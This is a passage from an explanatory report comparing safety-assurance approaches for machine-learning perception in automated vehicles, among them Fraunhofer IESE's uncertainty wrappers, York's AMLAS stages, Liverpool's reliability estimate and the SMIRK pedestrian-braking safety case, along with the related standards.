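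### Detecting use outside the ODD

The sign study and the blood-cell study used only cases within the intended scope, and neither included a scope model, which is the hardest part of the wrapper to test.

A simple scope model checks a boundary, such as whether the GPS position is in Germany. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more general detectors that look for unfamiliar images, because these may catch a problem that nobody foresaw when defining the ODD. But the stop-sign calculation does not count any benefit from these detectors, because there was no representative sample from outside the ODD.

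Developers can measure how often the detector raises a false alarm by testing it on images from inside the ODD. They can also test two detectors on images from outside the ODD, such as French signs and flooded roads, to see which recognises more of them. Neither test measures the share of all out-of-scope situations that a detector will catch on the road. For example, a detector that recognises 99% of the French signs might miss every redesigned German sign.

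The GPS check, by contrast, deals with one known cause, so developers can estimate from fleet data how often cars cross the border and how often GPS gets the country wrong. A wrapper's figure for scope compliance is therefore easier to defend when it comes from a boundary check than from a similarity measure.

### From uncertainty to decisions

The car still has to do something with the estimate. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, compare several options for two vehicles driving in a platoon. The following vehicle must be able to stop if the leader brakes hard, and how hard the leader can brake depends on the road's friction. If F is the follower's stopping distance, v the leader's speed, μ the friction coefficient and g gravitational acceleration, the safe gap is roughly

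d = F − v² / (2μg)

Without a measurement, engineers must assume the best grip the leader could have, a μ of 1.1 in this study. At 70 km/h the leader then stops in 17.5 metres. If an ML component can establish that μ is only 0.8, the leader needs 24.1 metres, and the follower can drive 6.6 metres closer. An estimate that is too low is dangerous because the leader can stop in a shorter distance than the follower allowed for.

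The simplest pattern is a supervisor, which accepts the estimate if its uncertainty is below a fixed threshold and otherwise uses the worst case. A margin selector receives the uncertainty for every possible friction value and picks the lowest value that is safe enough. Each also has an adaptive version, which allows more uncertainty when the situation is less risky. In the simulation, the permitted uncertainty was one in 100,000 while a human driver supervised the vehicle and one in a million otherwise.

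| Method | Average gap, 0.1 s reaction time | Average gap, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One fixed uncertainty for all situations | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best pattern shortens the gap by 4.3 metres, which is about 29% for a fast automatic controller and 13% for a reaction time like a human driver's. The basic supervisor saves about 2 metres, and using the full range of friction values saves about 2 more. Adapting the threshold to the situation adds only about 0.3 metres, although Groß and colleagues emphasise it in their conclusions. It might matter more where risk varies more than it did in their simulation. ISO 26262 limits this adaptation, because engineers must not divide driving into such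 fine situations that the required integrity level drops inappropriately.

The researchers derived the uncertainties in this simulation from an assumed normal distribution of friction errors, not from a wrapper. With such a distribution, one can calculate a probability of one in a million without observing a single failure. A wrapper would need data to support a limit that low. Even for a limit of one in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence, it would need about 690,000 independent cases in a single group, with no errors among them. The lowest limit in the traffic-sign study was about 700 times higher than one in 100,000. Groß and colleagues also leave open how to treat errors that persist from one moment to the next or affect several components at once.

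IESE's part of the LOPAAS project extended the same idea from single measurements to the risk of a whole manoeuvre. According to Fraunhofer, the researchers replaced fixed worst-case assumptions with an assessment of the current situation, using causal Bayesian networks, which represent how risk factors influence one another. In a warehouse, for example, a driverless forklift could use a worker's task and earlier movements at that spot to estimate whether the worker is likely to step into its path, and brake early only if so. Adler said in 2023 that the approach worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. He gave no accident or braking figures, and said that work on city traffic and motorways was still to be done.

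### Standards for uncertainty

A carmaker can use a supplier's uncertainty figure only if both define uncertainty the same way. DIN SPEC 92005, a German document on uncertainty in machine learning, defines the basic terms, surveys the available methods and sets general requirements for developing and using them, according to AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The German standards institute, DIN (2024), offers the 46-page document for free. The consortium that wrote it had a deputy chairman from Fraunhofer IESE.

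The German economics ministry is funding UncertAInty, a 30-month project with partners from industry, research and standardisation. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, the project aims to describe uncertainties in AI clearly, make them measurable and standardise them as part of developing ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international technical specification.

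## How York's AMLAS and other approaches differ

IESE's researchers begin with a tolerable failure rate and work out what evidence would support it, whereas researchers at the University of York begin with the steps developers follow to build a learned component and attach an argument to each step. York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), combines a process with reusable argument patterns, which are pieces of a safety case with blanks for the component, its requirements and its evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the original instructions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with an example close to IESE's, a camera-based detector for stop signs.

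### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS runs alongside development. In each stage, the engineers fill in an argument pattern with what they have just produced, and the completed patterns together form the safety case for the component. If a test fails in a late stage, the engineers may have to go back and collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

| Stage | What the engineers do | York's stop-sign example |
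|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Give the component its share of the vehicle's safety requirements | The detector must find stop signs early enough for the car to stop |
| Safety requirements | Turn that share into measurable requirements on the model | A detection score of at least 0.90 in every listed kind of weather and light |
| Data | Specify, collect and check the data | German images, minus the signs that UK roads do not have |
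| Learning | Train several models, choose one and record the reasons | A YOLO detector that starts from a truck's perception model |
| Verification | Test the chosen model independently of its developers | Extra images of fog, low light and partly hidden signs |
| Deployment | Check the model on the vehicle's hardware and plan its monitoring | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

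AMLAS is strongest at the scoping stage. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this number by the number of stop signs a car passes in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the engineers also work out how many frames the car needs before it reacts. They use the car's top speed and worst-case braking distance to calculate how far away the sign must be when the detector finds it.

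In York's example, this leads to three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, keep reports of nonexistent signs to fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The figures are illustrative, like IESE's, but the reasoning behind them is more complete, because IESE's stop-sign calculation takes its target of 0.002 as given and leaves out false alarms. Whether York's false-alarm limit is adequate still depends heavily on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1% means a false sign about every ten seconds, which is tolerable only if the car waits until several frames show the same sign.

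The engineers next translate the three requirements into one that developers can test on a model. York's example uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, and sets the minimum at 0.90. The engineers must then show that a model meeting this minimum would satisfy all three original requirements, which they could not do with these figures. A detector that raised no false alarms and placed every box well, but found the sign in only 90% of frames, would score 0.90 and still fall short of the required 95%. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among their open questions.

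Under AMLAS, data must have four properties:

- **Relevance:** the images resemble what the car's own camera will see where the car will drive.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are right, which in the example means that each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- **Balance:** each kind of sign appears often enough. The example asks for equal numbers of every sign in the UK's Highway Code.
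- **Completeness:** the images cover the conditions in which the detector has to work.

Completeness is hard to achieve. York's example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That is 1,728 combinations, although not all of them can occur. When the developers in the example find too few images of heavy rain, they add synthetic ones.

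Relevance can also be harder to achieve than the example suggests, because German images still lack British streets and left-hand traffic after the foreign signs are removed.

The deployment stage of AMLAS checks whether the model behaves in the car as it did in testing, which IESE's calculation assumes. A car's computer may need a compressed model that stores its weights less precisely, so York's engineers run the tests again on the final hardware. They also plan for monitoring after release. When AMLAS was applied to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, the team found a hazard during deployment that the designers had missed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue, so the team had to revise its hazard analysis.

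### A test set that looks for trouble

For the final test, York's Paterson and colleagues recommend filling the verification set with realistic but difficult cases chosen to make the model fail, whereas IESE needs a representative set. For a stop-sign detector, the difficult cases include combinations of conditions that have troubled human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk.

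A failure rate measured on York's set therefore doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road. It will probably be too high because the set contains so many difficult images, but it could be too low if the team overlooked a common condition that causes failures. However, York's set can expose a weakness that hardly affects IESE's average. In the stop-sign example, the testers keep adding artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then check whether the car could encounter fog that thick.

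A developer can use both kinds of test, York's to support IESE's ALARP claim and a separate representative set to provide the miss rate.

### Arguments from known weaknesses

Some researchers organise the safety case around known ways that neural networks fail. A network may, for example, change its answer after a tiny change to the image. The safety case would name that weakness, show how often it occurs, and describe the countermeasure and how much of the weakness remains. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* (Burton, Hellert and colleagues, 2022) combines an estimate of the component's overall performance with evidence that developers have evaluated such weaknesses and reduced their effect, both in design and in operation. Burton was at Fraunhofer IKS, and his co-authors came from Continental, Volkswagen, Bosch and another Fraunhofer institute.

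This shows developers where to look, which a failure rate alone does not. But when Kläs and colleagues reviewed arguments that combine many techniques, they found that one toolkit for neural networks linked its tests and monitors to a numerical top claim with no explanation of why, together, they were enough to meet it. Kläs and colleagues thought an earlier pattern by Burton, in which each piece of evidence has to exceed a stated measurement target, might be compatible with their own structure.

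### Liverpool's reliability estimate

The calculation most similar to IESE's comes from a group led from the University of Liverpool. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) also estimate the probability that a component will get its next input wrong. Unlike IESE, they use each test image to learn about similar images as well.

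They divide all possible inputs into small cells, so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. If wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and fᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong, the overall probability of error is

p = Σ wᵢfᵢ

They estimate wᵢ from data on how people will use the system, and fᵢ by trying many slightly altered inputs within the cell. In a small example, the inputs are points on a square with 62,500 cells. The model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, but the formula gives an error probability of only 0.49%. (The upper limit at 97.5% confidence is barely higher in the paper. If the figure in its variance column really is a variance, the paper's own formula gives about 0.9%.)

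For the lower estimate, Dong and colleagues assume that the model's majority answer is correct in any cell without labelled data, and most cells have none. A model that is wrong throughout such a cell therefore counts as right, so a safety assessor should question the assumption. Dong and colleagues state it openly and hope that later research will relax it, but until then an ordinary test on representative images is the safer basis for a limit.

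Photographs have too many possible cells to examine them all, so the researchers compress the images to a few dimensions and sample some of the cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a small wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Training the robot's detector to resist small image changes cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers concluded that such training can reduce reliability if it lowers accuracy too much.

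Dong and colleagues' method also links the safety of the whole system to that of the component. They list hazards, draw a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident), and work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a tolerable error rate for the component. For the underwater vehicle, they wanted to use human divers as the benchmark, but there was hardly any data on divers' performance. IESE uses the same kind of fault-tree analysis to set its target, but its formula also accounts for use outside the ODD, runtime monitors and wrong labels. Dong and colleagues instead assume that the data represent actual use. They admit that this assumption often fails, because developers tend to balance their training data.

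### Who decides what is safe enough

Adler and Kläs wrote for KAN that AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. This is correct, and York intended it. Hawkins and colleagues require the engineers of the whole system to define acceptable risk, stating their criteria explicitly and taking them from a comparable existing system, from standards, or from people who know the application well. The AMLAS argument then assumes that the component received the right requirements. Engineers must prove this in the vehicle's own safety case, for which York offers separate guidance called SACE.

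IESE's method also takes its numerical target from the vehicle level, so the two methods differ less here than the criticism suggests. The main difference is that IESE also requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so a component that meets its target still fails if the developer could have improved it at reasonable cost. Under AMLAS, the component's safety case is complete once the component meets its requirements. York's engineers choose the best compromise among the models that pass, but the component argument does not require them to look for a better one.

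Leaving others to set the level of safety can go wrong in practice. The developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system with a full AMLAS safety case, took their 93% accuracy requirement from an example in York's guidance, then confirmed by experiment that their system could meet it. Neither step establishes how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable.

### Whether "sufficient" can be divided

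A safety case is easier to review if each sub-claim can be judged separately. Wolny, Vock and colleagues argue in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (2025) that AMLAS does not allow this. Adler of IESE is one of the four authors, so the institute is partly defending its own design. AMLAS divides a claim of sufficient safety, over many steps, into claims that the training data are good enough and that the trained model is correct enough. But how good the data must be depends on the model, so a reviewer cannot judge one claim without the other.

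York's guidance describes the stages as interdependent and handles this through iteration, so engineers go back to the data if the model fails. That is a good way to develop a component, but it gives a reviewer no criterion for judging whether the data alone is good enough. This objection is strongest for training data, because once a model has passed an independent test, the quality of its training data matters little for the claim that failures are rare. IESE therefore leaves construction out of its target branch.

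IESE's own sub-claims are not independent either. The highest miss rate allowed for the stop-sign component depends on how often the car leaves its ODD and how many misses the monitor catches. The formula for this limit has the advantage of showing how much a better monitor can compensate for a worse model. IESE's ALARP branch has no such formula, so engineers must still judge whether to spend the next month on cleaner data or a better network.

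### Whether a list can be complete

Any argument from a list of requirements or weaknesses is open to the objection that the list may be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues concede that a complete description of open roads is particularly hard to write. They recommend that safety engineers and ML developers discuss the description with each other, and suggest adding a separate argument for why it is good enough, but they do not offer a way to prove that it is complete.

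IESE's target branch avoids part of this problem. A representative test counts a missed sign whatever the cause, even one nobody has thought of, so engineers don't need a complete list of weaknesses. But they must then show that the sample is representative, which requires knowing which conditions matter. They must also estimate how often the car will leave its ODD. Both methods miss an unknown danger that is too rare to appear in the sample.

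Wolny and colleagues found the same gap in the law. They report that neither the EU's AI Act nor its new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, explains why a product that meets all the requirements is safe.

### Whether to document data faults or count them

AMLAS requires developers to justify and document any mismatch between their data and their data requirements. Kläs and colleagues object that a documented fault still distorts the test result, so their formula counts wrong labels.

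York does set limits on faults. The accuracy requirement must state how much variation in labelling is acceptable, and in the example, trained staff label the images and someone checks a random sample. But AMLAS has no step that carries the result of that check into the failure rate. The two methods would fit together easily here, because IESE needs just such a random check to set its upper limit on the label-fault rate. The methods differ less on missing or unrepresentative data, since IESE has no formula for those faults yet. Paterson and colleagues likewise leave open how to justify the four data properties from a safety point of view.

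### A complete AMLAS safety case

AMLAS has had more practical use. Teams have applied it to a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis and to one that raises wildfire alerts. The most detailed public example is SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that a Swedish group from industry and research built in a driving simulator. Paterson and colleagues cite its safety case as independent evidence on AMLAS, although the AMLAS team gave SMIRK's developers a workshop.

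SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A small YOLOv5 network then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and a second network rejects objects that look unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks and a few common-sense rules, the car brakes. The developers kept the ODD as simple as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a speed of up to 70 km/h. Even so, AMLAS required 34 documents and other items of evidence.

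The independent test used about 209,000 images of figures and shapes that the developers had kept out of training. Within 80 metres, the pedestrian network alone produced 0.21 false detections per 100 images, just over twice the permitted 0.1. Adding the second network reduced this to 0.015. Children were the hardest to detect, but within 50 metres the system missed them in 0.8% of images, well below the 7% limit. In 25 simulated encounters, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 58 km/h, leaving about one second before impact.

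These results show that a team can complete the AMLAS process, but they are weaker as evidence of a failure rate. The pedestrian images come from 1,848 scripted scenes with only three human figures, so the number of independent trials is far below 209,000. The developers warn that a simulator contains only what someone puts in it, so the network was never exposed to the variety of harmless objects on a real road. The developers also found the usual scores confusing, because a pedestrian the network detects counts as a false detection if the box around them fits badly.

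The industrial partners worried so much about liability that the group largely removed the record of which company had contributed what. This helps explain why complete safety cases are rarely published.

IESE's stop-sign case, by comparison, uses invented figures for an imaginary component. Its experiments with real images test the uncertainty wrapper rather than the whole argument. Wolny and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet published a detailed safety case for AI in machinery, although ExamAI had recommended safety cases for that purpose.

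No one has shown by experiment that either method makes products safer. Wolny and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, which found that "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". Habli and Hawkins helped create AMLAS. Wolny and colleagues reply that the same is true of many software engineering methods, because convincing experiments are laborious and costly. That explanation is fair, but support for safety cases still comes mainly from expert agreement.

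### Standards and joint projects

The research groups work together more than their differing arguments suggest. York worked with IESE on pyAC and LOPAAS. LOPAAS contributed to ISO/PAS 8800, which treats the safety case as its central product and describes properties of AI systems that developers can use as claims. The specification also draws on KI Absicherung, a large German car industry project, and York counts it among the documents that AMLAS has supported.

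Two other standards cover the wider safety case. UL 4600 helps an assessor check whether the safety case for an autonomous product is reasonably complete and well formed, and lets a manufacturer include compliance with ISO 26262 as part of the argument. The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 applies to all industries and distinguishes between the safety of the overall solution, the product and its technical functions.

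None of these documents specifies when an argument is strong enough. Wolny and colleagues doubt that following them would guarantee acceptance by the authorities that approve products. Adler and Klaes raised the same problem about a British framework from the organisation Zenzic, which defines how to assess a safety case but not when to accept it. A supplier may also want to protect its designs by hiding the inner part of its argument from the manufacturer, which makes assessment even harder.

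Wolny and colleagues propose a public reference example to which anyone could attach objections and replies. They also favour introducing products gradually. A company would start with a few supervised vehicles, use field data to check the assumptions in its safety case, and add vehicles or reduce supervision only as the argument becomes stronger. This would reduce the problem that IESE's first product reaches the road before any field data exist.

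IESE and IKS are partners in Safe AI Engineering, a 2025–2028 project funded by the German economics ministry. IAA Transportation's *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event* announced a public presentation in Hanover on 16 September 2026, with demonstrations of how to integrate AI functions systematically into automated driving systems.
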